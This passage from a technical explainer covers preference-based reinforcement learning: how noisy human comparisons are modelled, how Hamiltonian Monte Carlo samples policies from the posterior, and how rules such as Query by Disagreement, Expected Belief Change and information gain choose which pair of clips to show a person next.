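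In this model, the probability of a mistake is exactly zero once the difference reaches M. In the example of policies A and B, with M = 3, the careless answer would permanently eliminate A. The model therefore protects against careless answers less well than the Gaussian does, unless the designer sets M above every possible difference.

Akrour and colleagues tested IBPS on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which had to drive up to another robot whose lights were on. They reduced the camera image to 16 states, 15 for combinations of the target's distance and direction and one for when no target was in sight. The robot had five actions and showed each behaviour for 80 time steps. The researchers acted as the experts, touching the robot's front sensors if the behaviour was better than the best so far and its back sensors if it was worse. M was 1/2.

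After five answers, the robot had learned to reach its target in all five runs. In one run, the expert mistakenly preferred a behaviour that spent much less time at the target. The weight on having no target in sight then rose above all the others and the robot's policy got worse, but it recovered after the next answer. The mistake can't have eliminated all the useful weights, though a larger one might have. This run shows that the system can recover from a human error, but a single case can't show how often it will.

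### How distrust leads to more mistakes

A second experiment varied both the person's actual reliability and the reliability assumed in the learner's model. A simulated robot had to reach one corner of a grid of 25 squares, and half of its attempted moves failed at random. A program answered in place of a person, and a limit M_E governed its mistakes. The corresponding limit in the learner's model was M_A. Each limit took the values 1, 1/2 and 1/4, with M_A never smaller than M_E. Akrour and colleagues ran each of the six combinations 21 times, with up to 60 answers per run.

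The expert's true reliability mattered most. The robot learned faster from a reliable expert whom it badly underrated (M_E = 1/4, M_A = 1) than from a less reliable one whom it rated correctly (both 1/2). Surprisingly, with M_E fixed at 1/4, the expert made more mistakes when the robot assumed M_A = 1 than when it assumed the correct 1/4, although the same program produced the answers in both cases.

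This happens because mistakes depend on the questions as well as on the person. With M_E = 1/4, the expert errs 24% of the time when two behaviours differ in utility by 0.05, but only 1% of the time when they differ by 0.2. A learner that assumes a less reliable expert (a larger M_A) draws weaker conclusions from each answer. If one set of weights puts the first behaviour ahead by 0.25 and another puts the second ahead by 0.25, an answer shifts the odds between them by a factor of about four when M_A = 1, but is enough to decide between them when M_A = 1/4. The learner with the larger M_A therefore improves more slowly and keeps showing the expert poor behaviours that are hard to rank, so she makes more mistakes. When the learner assumed that a reliable expert was reliable, the error rate fell quickly as the behaviours improved.

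Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) used the same noise model on more tasks in *Programming by Feedback*. In a pole-balancing task, the learner needed only two answers on average, whatever the two limits were, so misjudging the person matters little when a task is very easy. On the bicycle task, performance declined gradually as the noise increased.

The grid experiment left out every case in which the learner trusted people too much, so these results don't show that a learner should trust people as much as possible. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) covers that case in simulations and a user study, and reports that overestimating people's reliability can have dire effects on the learned reward. Estimating reliability from real answers worked better than using a default value, even when people's mistakes were systematic. This counts against fixing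 σr at 1 for every person and task.

A learner can also reduce mistakes by choosing easier questions. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proposes favouring queries whose answer the learner cannot predict but the person can give confidently. The learner has to calculate the person's confidence from its answer model, so a wrong noise scale would also make it misjudge which questions are easy.

### Mistakes with a pattern

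In all these models, the chance of a mistake depends only on the size of the difference between the clips. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied mistakes that depend on what the clips contain. They trained simulated walking and running robots on answers from a program, after making 10% to 40% of them wrong. Their main learner, RIME, is designed to filter out wrong answers. The table shows the average return on the running task over five runs, where higher is better.

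| Share of wrong answers | Chosen at random | Mostly on similar clips | On clips with nearly equal predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 652 | 585 | 550 |
| 20% | 555 | 568 | 455 |
| 30% | 473 | 381 | 182 |
| 40% | 309 | 270 | 2 |

Mistakes on similar clips did limited harm, probably because such clips usually deserve similar rewards anyway. Mistakes on clips with nearly equal predicted rewards did much more damage. The 2012 model allows for mistakes on close calls and can cope with them, but it assumes the person is right at least half the time, whereas Li and colleagues made every answer wrong when the predicted rewards differed by less than a certain margin. RIME also detects wrong answers by how strongly they contradict its predictions, and a mistake on a near-tie barely contradicts them.

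The pattern differed on a walking task, where mistakes on near-ties did less harm than random ones at every error rate up to 30%, and results varied widely between runs. Filtering didn't guarantee success either. On the running task, RIME was the best of four methods in only 6% of cases, even though it was the only one with a filter.

Li and colleagues also used vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to compare the clips. On a pole-balancing task, the smallest model answered wrongly 46% of the time, mostly on nearly identical images, but the agent still reached a return of −201. An agent trained with random mistakes at the same rate reached −2,237. This fits the 2012 assumption that errors cluster where clips are alike. Two larger models answered wrongly only 7% and 0.8% of the time, but their agents did somewhat worse than agents trained with random mistakes at the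 same rates. Those results come from single runs.

Errors follow a different pattern when the user overlooks one aspect of a clip. For example, two clips might show a robot carrying coffee past a laptop and a person. In the first, the robot stays farther from the person than in the second, which is worth 3 points to the user, but passes closer to the laptop, which subtracts 1 point. Under the logistic model, a user who weighs both will prefer the first clip with probability 0.88. If she watches only the laptop, the probability is 0.27. Asking her again won't correct this, because she will probably watch the laptop again, and a learner that treats her answers as independent will become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

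Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each feature its own attention level in the logistic model:

P(first clip preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ β_l w_l [φ_l(ξ_i) − φ_l(ξ_j)]))

Here φ_l(ξ) is the total amount of a feature l, such as closeness to the laptop, in clip ξ. The weight w_l is how much the user cares about that feature, and β_l is how much attention she pays to it. If β_l is zero, her answer is not used as evidence about that feature. In the coffee example, setting β to zero for distance from the person would let the learner treat the answer as evidence about the laptop alone.

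The robot first uses earlier demonstrations to identify the features the user taught poorly. It then asks her to focus on those features when she compares the clips, so that it doesn't have to guess what she is paying attention to, and sets β to zero for the other features. It also starts without strong assumptions about the poorly taught features, but keeps what it learned about the others.

Twelve people tried the system in a coffee-carrying simulation, answering ten questions on each of two tasks under each of four conditions. Explanations and the better starting distribution each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than expected from their separate effects. Participants also found the questions easier and reported a lower workload with explanations. However, they did not significantly prefer having explanations, and some disliked having to set the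 other goals aside.

In simulations where users had taught only one feature poorly, narrowing their attention with explanations helped over the first few queries, but then the results declined. Answers about a single feature carry no information about how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the user's attention as the learner's uncertainty falls, but they have not tested this.

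The 2012 distance could use similar weights, one for each part of the state and action. For the bicycle, a low weight on the force applied to the handlebars would reflect how hard that force is to see. Somebody would still have to find out what viewers notice, which Merker and colleagues don't measure. They assume that people attend to exactly the features the robot names. If people also pay some attention to other features, the learner will attribute their answers to the wrong feature.

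## Sampling policies from the posterior

Both the queries and the final policy come from samples of the posterior. With the settings of the 2012 experiments, the posterior is

P(θ | D) ∝ exp(−‖θ‖²/4) × ∏ Φ(z_n)^{y_n} (1 − Φ(z_n))^{1−y_n}

The exponential is the prior, and the answer model contributes one factor to the product for each answer, where y_n = 1 if the person chose the first clip. The number z_n is the difference between θ's distances from the two clips, divided by σr.

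We can use a simulator to estimate this expression for any single θ. But to turn it into a probability, we have to divide by its total over all θ, and no formula gives that total because each distance is an average over every clip a policy might produce. Even if the distances were simple functions of θ, a bell curve multiplied by many S-shaped curves would no longer be a bell curve. Adding up the values on a grid is also infeasible, since ten values for each of the bicycle's 100 parameters would make 10¹⁰⁰ grid points.

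Markov chain Monte Carlo methods sample from the posterior without computing its normalizing constant. They move from one θ to another by a rule that depends only on the ratio of the two posterior values, in which the constant cancels. In the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its probability. The simplest version proposes small random steps, so it crosses a large space slowly. Wilson and colleagues used Hybrid Monte Carlo (HMC), which physicists introduced in 1987 and most people now call Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

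### A puck on a frictionless surface

Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, explains HMC by picturing a puck that slides without friction over a surface of varying height. The puck's position is θ. The height of the surface is U(θ), minus the logarithm of the posterior expression above, so probable policies lie in the valleys. HMC also gives the puck a momentum p, with one number for each parameter. The momentum has no meaning for the policy and serves only to keep the puck moving. The total energy is

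H = U(θ) + Σ p_m²/2

Each round of HMC has three steps.

1. Draw a new momentum at random from a standard bell curve.
2. Simulate the puck's motion for L small steps of size ε. Each one updates the momentum by half a step, the position by a full step and the momentum by another half:

   p ← p − (ε/2)∇U(θ), then θ ← θ + εp, then p ← p − (ε/2)∇U(θ)

Here ∇U(θ) is the gradient, which lists the surface's slope along each parameter.
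3. Accept the end point as the next sample with probability min(1, exp(H_before − H_after)). Otherwise, stay at the old θ and count it again.

For example, with a single parameter and no answered queries, U = θ²/4 and its slope is θ/2. The puck starts at θ = 2 with momentum 1, and ε is 1. The first half step reduces the momentum to 0.5, the position moves to 2.5, and the last half step leaves a momentum of −0.125. The puck has climbed to a less probable value and lost most of its speed. Its energy has risen from 1.5 to 1.57, so HMC accepts the move with probability 0.93. Exact motion would keep the energy constant and HMC would accept every move, so the third step only corrects for the finite step size. Without the random kick at the start of each round, the puck could never climb higher than its initial energy allowed.

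HMC's advantage over small random steps increases with the number of parameters. In an idealised case with independent parameters, Neal estimates that computing time grows as the 5/4 power of the number of parameters for HMC and as the square for random steps. By that rule, the bicycle's 100 parameters would take about 14 times as long as the acrobot's 12 with HMC, and about 69 times as long with random steps.

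### Deriving the gradient

HMC needs the slope of the log posterior in each parameter θ_m, which is minus the slope of U. The prior contributes −θ_m/2, a pull towards zero that gets stronger with distance. If the person chose the first clip, her answer contributes

∂ log Φ(z)/∂θ_m = [N(z)/Φ(z)] × (1/σr) × [∂d(ξ_j, θ)/∂θ_m − ∂d(ξ_i, θ)/∂θ_m]

where N(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. If she chose the second clip, −N(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) replaces the first bracket.

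The ratio N(z)/Φ(z) determines how strongly each answer influences the sampler. It is 0.06 at z = 2, where the policy already predicts the answer well, 0.8 at z = 0, and 5.2 at z = −5, where the answer strongly contradicts the policy. The sampler therefore moves mainly in response to answers that the current θ predicts poorly, including any careless ones.

What remains is the slope of the expected distance d(ξ, θ). The distance f between two given clips doesn't depend on θ. Only the probabilities of the clips ξ* that the policy produces do. Since the derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P,

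∂d(ξ, θ)/∂θ_m = Σ f(ξ, ξ*) ∂P(ξ* | θ)/∂θ_m = E[ f(ξ, ξ*) × ∂ log P(ξ* | θ)/∂θ_m ]

where the sum runs over all clips (an integral, if states are continuous). This is the score-function identity, and it turns a derivative of an average into an average that simulation can estimate. The logarithm of a clip's probability is a sum of log transition probabilities and log action probabilities. The transition probabilities don't contain θ, so their derivatives are zero, which leaves

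∂d(ξ, θ)/∂θ_m = E[ f(ξ, ξ*) × Σ_k ∂ log P(a_k | s_k, θ)/∂θ_m ]

For the softmax policy, the derivative with respect to the weights of action b is φ(s_k) × (1 − P(b | s_k, θ)) if the policy took action b at step k, and −φ(s_k) × P(b | s_k, θ) if it took another. The learner doesn't need the transition probabilities, but it still has to run the policy in the simulator, because the average is over clips that the policy would produce there.

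The cart from the earlier example illustrates the full calculation. Its policy has one parameter, θ, and pushes right with probability 1/(1 + e^{−θ}). At θ = 0, which is candidate C, the cart pushes right half the time, so its four possible clips are equally likely. Each right push adds 0.5 to the sum of derivatives, and each left push subtracts 0.5.

| Clip produced by the policy | Sum of derivatives | Distance to first clip | Distance to second clip | (Second − first) × sum |
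|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| right, left | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| left, right | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| left, left | −1 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The last column averages 2, which is the slope of z when σr = 1. For this candidate z = −1, so N(z)/Φ(z) is 1.53 and the answer "first" adds about 3.1 to the slope of the log posterior. The prior adds nothing to the slope at θ = 0, so the puck accelerates towards policies that push right more often.

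The derivation printed in the 2012 paper has two errors. It puts an extra minus sign in front of the slope of the distance. In the table, the distance to the first clip has a slope of −2.5, because pushing right more often brings the policy closer to a clip in which the cart goes right twice, but the printed formula would give +2.5. A program with that sign would push the sampler away from policies that fit the answers, and the accept-or-reject step would then reject many of its moves. The method learned all four tasks, so this error is probably only in the text. The paper also gives the bell curve N(z) a variance of σr², although z has already been divided by σr. The variance should be 1, which makes no difference in the experiments because σr was 1.

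### The price of reusing every answer

The learner estimates each slope from N simulated clips. Both distances in a comparison can use the same N clips, since both recorded clips begin in the same state. Sharing the clips also makes the estimate steadier. In the cart example, the estimated slope of z has a standard deviation of 2/√N with shared clips and 5.6/√N with separate ones. But different comparisons usually have different start states, so each needs its own clips. The learner also has to simulate all the clips again at every step, because the puck changes θ.

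One round of HMC therefore requires simulating about N × L × |D| clips, where |D| is the number of answers so far. Wilson and colleagues give no values for N or L, but Neal suggests starting with L = 100 for a fairly difficult problem. With that value, N = 10 and 50 answers, the learner would simulate 50,000 clips to propose a single new policy. For the bicycle's 300-step clips, that is 15 million simulated steps. A useful sample contains many policies. The learner also samples afresh after each answer, so doubling the number of questions roughly quadruples the total work.

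In 2013, Akrour and colleagues granted that a distribution over policies lets the learner sample policies directly, but objected that updating it after each added preference takes a lot of computation because of the simulated runs required. Their method scores a set of weights against recorded behaviours with a single multiplication, so that step needs no simulation.

The computation saves the person work because the learner can use her comparison of two clips to evaluate any policy it later considers. Wirth and colleagues describe a different approach that ranks policies by having an expert compare their clips directly. It needs no distance between clips, but it can't reuse the expert's answers for new policies, so it requires a great many of them.

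Computing each gradient from a few randomly chosen past answers would reduce computation, but Betancourt (2015) argues in *The Fundamental Incompatibility of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Data Subsampling* that this destroys the long, coherent motion that makes HMC efficient.

### What noisy estimates do to the sampler

Standard Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) requires exact values of the log posterior density, up to a constant, and its gradient. Here the preference learner can only estimate them. *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Chen, Fox and Guestrin, 2014) proves that when the gradient is noisy, HMC's simulated motion no longer preserves the target distribution, and the distribution of samples becomes steadily more spread out. For the preference learner, this would mean sampling policies that are more varied than the answers to its queries justify. The noise in the paper's analysis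 comes from computing the gradient on only part of the data, but the argument applies equally to noise from simulated clips.

An exact accept-or-reject step can correct the distortion, but it rejects most long runs because they accumulate too much error. Chen and colleagues instead added friction, which removes the energy that the noise adds. With the right amount of friction, the motion preserves the target distribution again, but choosing that amount requires knowing roughly how large the noise is.

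The accept-or-reject step in the 2012 method also depends on estimated distances, which causes a separate problem. Medina-Aguayo, Lee and Roberts (2015) studied two ways of handling estimated probabilities in *Stability of Noisy Metropolis-Hastings*. The first is to estimate both the old and the new value again at every round. The chain then doesn't generally settle on the target distribution, and in some cases it doesn't settle on any distribution, but under suitable conditions the error shrinks to zero as the number of simulations per estimate grows. The second is to keep the old estimate until the chain moves. This is exact if the estimates are right on average, but a chain that draws a much too favourable estimate can stay stuck at the same θ for a long time.

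Estimates of Φ(z) are biased even when the estimated distances are unbiased. Suppose the true z is 2 and simulation adds a normal error with standard deviation 1. The average estimate is then Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, whereas Φ(2) is 0.98. A sampler that kept its old estimates would therefore treat the person as less reliable than σr implies. Simulating more clips reduces this bias but requires proportionately more computation.

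Lindsten and Doucet (2016), in *Pseudo-Marginal Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, designed a version of HMC for likelihoods that have to be estimated, and it significantly outperformed standard HMC in their experiments. Wilson and colleagues didn't have this method in 2012, and they don't discuss how simulation noise affects their samples. Their sampler found policies that did well on four small tasks, but this doesn't show that it sampled correctly from the posterior. Correct sampling matters for choosing queries, because a learner with a wrong estimate of its uncertainty may choose the wrong queries.

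### Returning one policy

The method draws a large set of policy samples and returns the one with the highest posterior probability as the MAP policy. Wilson and colleagues mention averaging over the samples as an alternative but do not use it in their experiments.

The MAP policy and the average over the posterior can disagree when the posterior has several peaks, because a high peak may contain little probability. Suppose that a narrow peak, with a standard deviation of 0.1, contains 20% of the probability and a broad one, with a standard deviation of 1, contains the other 80%. The narrow peak is 2.5 times as high, so the MAP policy comes from there. Suppose also that the bicycle is leaning, and that policies in the broad peak steer left with probability 0.9 while those in the narrow peak do so with probability 0.1. Averaging the action probabilities over the posterior gives a probability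 of 0.74 for steering left, whereas the MAP policy gives 0.1.

The mismatch between a peak's height and its probability grows with the number of parameters. If two peaks are equally high but one is 10% narrower in each of 100 directions, the narrower one has about 1/38,000 as much probability. Choosing among samples gives some protection against selecting such a narrow peak, since a few thousand draws would probably miss it. However, the chosen policy may be far from the top of any peak. Among 1,000 independent draws from the 100-parameter prior, the one with the highest density would typically have less than a trillionth of the density at the centre.

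Averaging also has drawbacks. The learner has to store every sampled policy and evaluate them all at every step, and a mixture of two good strategies can be a bad one. If half the samples take the garden robot round the left of the flower bed and half take it round the right, a robot that follows the average may switch back and forth between the routes. Averaging the policies' parameters would be riskier still, because the midpoint between two peaks of the posterior may be a policy that none of the query answers support.

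Both approaches depend on the sampler having found the important peaks. Neal warns that HMC is as vulnerable to isolated peaks as other methods that move locally, because the puck rarely has enough energy to cross a region of very low probability. He advises starting several runs from different places to detect the problem. However, pooling runs that each stayed in one peak is not a valid solution, because the number of samples in each peak would then reflect the starting points. Wilson and colleagues found that one of their selection rules often paired policies from different peaks, so their sampler evidently reached more than one.

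### Plateaus

Very different policy parameters can produce the same behaviour. Wilson and colleagues call regions of the policy space where this happens plateaus, and say they caused the repetitive queries that random selection produced in two of the tasks.

Some plateaus follow from the softmax formula. Adding the same list of numbers to the weights of every action multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels. The bicycle policy has 20 features, so 20 of its 100 dimensions have no effect on its behavior. In the mountain car task, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, the policy has eight features and two actions, so eight of its 16 dimensions are redundant. Answers to queries cannot narrow the posterior in these directions, and only the prior keeps the samples from drifting arbitrarily far.

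Other plateaus are only approximately flat. Once an action scores far higher than its alternatives, the policy takes it almost every time, so enlarging the weights further changes almost nothing. Weights that matter only in situations the short clips never reach also don't affect the answers.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) moves at constant speed where the posterior is flat, so flat directions don't block it. It has difficulty when a whole region of policies behaves in the same wrong way. The preference answers make all these policies about equally unlikely, so there is hardly any gradient to lead the sampler out. Plateaus also make the spread of the sampled parameters a misleading measure of uncertainty, since samples that are far apart may produce the same behavior.

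This is a reason to compare policies by what they do. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Using Trajectory Data to Improve Bayesian Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, did so in a method that learns from rewards. They measured how much two policies differ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions over trajectories, a standard measure that is zero when the distributions are identical. They proved that the difference in expected reward between policies θ and θ′ is at most

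R_max × √2 × [ √KL(θ‖θ′) + √KL(θ′‖θ) ]

where R_max is the largest reward a trajectory can earn. Two policies on a perfectly flat plateau have zero divergence and must therefore earn the same, however far apart their parameters are. The transition probabilities cancel in this measure too, so estimating it doesn't require a model of the environment.

### Cheaper approximations

Keeping the old samples and reweighting them can save computation. Akrour and colleagues did this for their distribution over utility weights. After each answer, they multiplied each sample's importance weight by the probability the sample gave to that answer. They ran a new Markov chain only when too few samples still carried much weight, as measured by the effective number of samples, 1/Σw², where the importance weights w add up to one. If half of 1,000 equally weighted samples gave the answer a probability of 0.9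 and half gave it 0.1, the effective number would fall to about 610. In the 2012 model, the same approach would require simulated clips only for the newest comparison until the next resampling.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, replace the Markov chain with a Bayesian bootstrap. Their learner keeps a distribution over rewards and the environment's dynamics, and computes a policy from each sample. For each sample, it randomly perturbs the loss function used in an ordinary fit. Each comparison collected during learning stays in the loss with probability 0.75, and each comparison from an existing dataset stays with probability 0.6. A random draw from the prior also shifts the point towards which the prior pulls the reward parameters. The learner then minimises the perturbed loss and treats the resulting fit as a sample from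 the posterior.

For the 2012 model, a corresponding procedure would choose θ to maximise

Σ ζ_n log P(y_n | ξ_i, ξ_j, θ) − ‖θ − θ′‖²/4

where ζ_n is 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise 0, and θ′ is a draw from the prior. With no answers, the best fit is θ′ itself, which is an exact sample from the prior. With many answers, the fits vary according to how much the conclusion depends on particular ones. A single careless answer would drop out of about a quarter of the fits, leaving some samples that it hadn't affected.

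Fitting tolerates noisy gradients much better than HMC does, and separate fits can run in parallel and end up in different peaks. Each fit would still need simulated clips for every comparison it includes, and the samples are only approximate. After one answer, a quarter of the samples would not reflect it at all. After 100, the answers would count on average as if there were only 75, which makes the distribution too broad.

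Agnihotri and colleagues report that the bootstrapped learner found better policies than two earlier preference-based methods on two small control problems, one of them a mountain car. Their theoretical guarantee covers the version with exact posterior samples, so the evidence for the bootstrap comes from these experiments and a further test with image generation.

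## Choosing which pair of clips to show next

The learner also uses the sampled policies to produce the next query. Wilson and colleagues point out that clip comparisons, unlike the examples in many learning problems, don't come from an existing collection such as a set of photographs, so the learner has to construct each one from a start state and two clips. There are too many combinations to search them all, so the learner generates candidates at random and uses a selection rule to decide which one the person sees.

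### Where candidates come from

As in the learning loop above, each candidate query combines a start state from the designer's start-state distribution with two policies from the posterior. Wilson and colleagues compared their selection rules with a baseline that always draws both policies from the prior, ignoring every earlier answer. Any advantage over this baseline therefore reflects both drawing from the posterior and choosing among the draws.

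The start-state distribution can simply be uniform over a range for each state variable. The designer can also exclude states they consider useless, such as those where the bicycle has already crashed. A narrow distribution limits what the learner can find out. If every clip starts near balance and stays there, the answers give no information about how the person would want a steep lean corrected.

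A broad start-state distribution wastes candidates. Suppose the rider's actions make a visible difference from only one start state in 50. Each candidate then has a 2% chance of being useful, so the chance that at least one is useful is 18% with 10 candidates and 87% with 100. A good selection rule can make up for a poorly chosen start-state distribution, but only by simulating and rejecting many useless clips.

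Some later methods search for the start state instead of drawing it. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) describes optimising the start state and both action sequences together. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the environment itself. In its delivery task, for example, the program can change a road's surface from grass to gravel, so that two hypotheses about the user that implied the same best route now imply different ones.

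CRED keeps a distribution over reward weights and runs one search inside another. For a given environment, the inner search samples sets of weights, keeps those that differ most in direction, and computes a good trajectory for each. It then scores every pair of trajectories by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights. The outer search uses Bayesian optimisation to predict, from the scores so far, which environment to try next.

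Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users in each of three tasks. The correlation between the true and the learned rewards reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft in wind, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and 0.906 for the delivery task. Without the search over environments, CRED learned more slowly or ended with a lower correlation. Picking environments at random was usually worse too, except in a delivery-task baseline that also used random trajectories. Those trajectories varied more because they did not have to reach the goal.

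That baseline did less well with people. In a study, 25 participants answered six queries per task under each method. On the table task, the median correlation was 0.97 for CRED and 0.75 for the random baseline, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the delivery task, the medians were 0.78 and 0.57. Participants also rated CRED's comparisons as easier, with a median of 6 out of 7 against 4.5. The researchers had told participants which behaviour to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so the study tested how well the queries conveyed a known preference.

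The 2012 method could use a similar search over start states, since its simulator can already start from any state. But the search would take a lot of computation, which Tung and colleagues list as a limitation of their own nested version.

### Query by Disagreement

Query by Disagreement (QBD) adapts an older technique called query by committee, in which a learner samples two classifiers and asks for a label only when they classify an example differently. Two policies almost never produce identical clips, so QBD needs a measure of how much they differ. Wilson and colleagues use the expected distance between their clips from a shared start state:

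g = E[ f(ξ_i, ξ_j) ], with ξ_i produced by θ_i and ξ_j by θ_j

The rule works as follows.

1. Draw a start state, and draw two policies from the posterior.
2. Run each policy several times for K steps, and average the distances between one policy's clips and the other's to estimate g.
3. If g exceeds a threshold t, run each policy once more from that state and show the person the two new clips.
4. Otherwise, go back to the first step. After a set number of failures, use the start state and policies that gave the largest g.

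Wilson and colleagues choose the threshold t so that Φ(t/σr) = 0.95, which makes t about 1.645 when σr = 1. They don't explain why they use 0.95, but its effect follows from the triangle inequality. A policy's distances from two clips can't differ by more than the distance between the clips. So if the clips are closer than t, the difference divided by σr is below 1.645, and the answer model gives each answer a probability below 0.95, whatever the target policy. The threshold screens out these pairs.

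The screening is imperfect because g is an average and the person sees fresh clips, which may be closer than t. Clips farther apart than t can also be uninformative. The two cart clips from the earlier example are 4 apart, but candidate B is equally far from both and gives each answer a probability of one half.

QBD is attractive in practice because the person usually sees clips that are visibly different. The two policies also often come from different peaks of the posterior, so her answer can settle early which peak to favor.

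QBD's main weakness is that it can choose clips that differ only by chance, even when the policies agree. Suppose the learner has established that the garden robot should go round either side of the flower bed with equal probability. Two policies that both do this produce clips that are 3 apart on average, counting positions only, so QBD accepts them. If one clip goes left and the other right, each is on average 3 away from the clips that any remaining policy would produce. Every policy therefore gives even odds on which clip will be preferred, and the learner gains nothing from the answer.

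The fixed threshold is also easier to pass in some tasks than in others. If the bicycle distances use the raw action values, two clips are at least 2 apart whenever the riders twist the handlebars in opposite directions at a single step. Nearly every pair of 300-step clips would then pass, and QBD would simply draw two policies from the posterior and show the resulting clips with almost no filtering.

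### Expected Belief Change

Expected Belief Change (EBC) is more selective. The learner generates a set of candidates and picks the one whose answer should change the posterior most. Wilson and colleagues measure the change caused by an answer y with the variational distance:

V(y) = ∫ | P(θ | D) − P(θ | D, y) | dθ

This is 0 if the answer changes nothing and approaches 2 if the old and new posteriors hardly overlap. Since the learner doesn't yet know the answer, it weights the two possibilities by their predicted probabilities:

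EBC = P(y = 1 | D) × V(1) + P(y = 0 | D) × V(0)

For a question with two answers, this has a much simpler form, which Wilson and colleagues do not derive. Let p(θ) be the probability of the answer "first" if θ is the target, and let p̄ be the average of p(θ) over the current posterior, which is the learner's own prediction. Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | D, y = 1) = P(θ | D) × p(θ)/p̄

The number p̄ is the new posterior's normalising constant divided by the old one's. Substituting this into the variational distance gives

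V(1) = E| 1 − p(θ)/p̄ | = E| p(θ) − p̄ | / p̄

where E is the average over the current posterior. Multiplying by the probability of the answer, p̄, cancels the denominator and leaves E|p(θ) − p̄|. For the answer "second", 1 − p(θ) replaces p(θ) and 1 − p̄ replaces p̄. The gap between them has the same size, so this answer contributes the same amount, and

EBC = 2 × E| p(θ) − p̄ |

To calculate EBC, the learner needs only each sampled policy's prediction of the answer. It averages the predictions, measures how far each is from the average, and doubles the mean distance. EBC reaches its maximum of 1 when half of the sampled policies predict one answer with certainty and half predict the other with certainty.

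We can check this with the three cart policies. Their probabilities for "first" are 0.933, 0.500 and 0.159, which average 0.531. They differ from that average by 0.403, 0.031 and 0.372, a mean gap of 0.268, so EBC is about 0.537. Under the original definition, the answer "first" would change the three posterior probabilities by 0.506 in total and "second" would change them by 0.572. The expected change is therefore 0.531 × 0.506 + 0.469 × 0.572, which is also 0.537.

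The formula also shows that a wide spread in a redundant direction of the softmax policy's parameters doesn't raise the EBC score, because two settings of θ that always produce the same behaviour predict the same answer. EBC gives a score of zero to the two garden clips that QBD accepted.

Wilson and colleagues calculate EBC less directly. They estimate the predicted answer from posterior samples, as above, but estimate the ratio of normalising constants separately from prior samples, which they say avoids further posterior sampling. By the simplification, the learner already has this ratio. Prior samples also estimate it poorly late in learning. If each answer rules out half of the remaining policies, only about one prior sample in a million still fits after 20 answers, and the estimate depends almost entirely on whichever sample fits best.

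The resulting error can be large. Suppose one prior sample dominates the estimate in the cart example and behaves like candidate A. The estimated p̄ is then 0.933 instead of 0.531, and the estimated expected change is about 3.1, although the true value is 0.537 and no query can have an expected change above 1. Wilson and colleagues don't report how accurate their estimates were.

### Information gain and volume removal

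Most later work on choosing comparisons uses one of two other scores. Both depend on the same predictions p(θ).

Information gain is the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty about θ, measured in bits. For a question with two answers it equals

H(p̄) − E[ H(p(θ)) ], where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the target policy, because the person's answers are unreliable. For the cart query, the two terms are 0.9973 and 0.6617, so the gain is about 0.336 bits. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work that used this kind of measure, but they chose the variational distance because it is symmetric and compares probabilities directly.

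Volume removal aims to cut away wrong hypotheses. It scores a pair of clips by the share of the hypotheses' total weight that the answer is expected to remove. Each answer multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability of that answer under that hypothesis. The answer "first" has probability p̄ and removes 1 − p̄ of the total weight, while "second" has probability 1 − p̄ and removes p̄. The score is therefore 2p̄(1 − p̄), which is highest when the learner considers both answers equally likely.

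The score is flawed because it depends only on p̄. If the two clips are identical, every policy predicts even odds and the score is 0.5, the maximum. Either answer then halves the weight of every policy, and rescaling the posterior restores the original weights. The cart query scores slightly less, even though it separates the policies. The table compares the cart query with four others.

| Query | Probability of "first" under the remaining policies | EBC | Information gain (bits) | Volume removal |
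|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart clips | 0.93, 0.50 and 0.16, for a third of the posterior each | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.498 |
| Identical clips | 0.5 for all | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Even split, certain answers | 1 for half, 0 for half | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Even split, doubtful answers | 0.7 for half, 0.3 for half | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.500 |
| Uneven split, certain answers | 1 for 90%, 0 for 10% | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.180 |

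EBC and information gain agree on the extremes but rank the last two queries differently. In the doubtful query, the person would give the less likely answer 30% of the time whichever half of the posterior is right. In the uneven one, she would answer without hesitation, but the learner can already guess her answer. EBC is slightly higher for the doubtful query, whereas information gain is four times as high for the uneven one. This is because EBC grows in proportion to the gaps between predictions, while information gain grows roughly with their square when the answer is close to even, so small gaps add little to it.

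Allowing for careless answers affects the two scores differently. Replacing each prediction p with 0.9p + 0.05 shrinks every gap between predictions by a tenth, so EBC falls by a tenth for every query and the ranking of queries under a given posterior stays the same. Information gain falls by a larger fraction for queries whose predictions are near 0 or 1. In the table, the uneven query's information gain drops from four times the doubtful query's to about three times.

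### Questions that people find easy

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Biyik and four co-authors proved that a query made of identical options maximises volume removal, however many options it contains. In their example, a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second are equally likely. Volume removal favours a question that splits this range in half, such as whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. Nobody can tell those two speeds apart, though the question would be ideal for someone who could.

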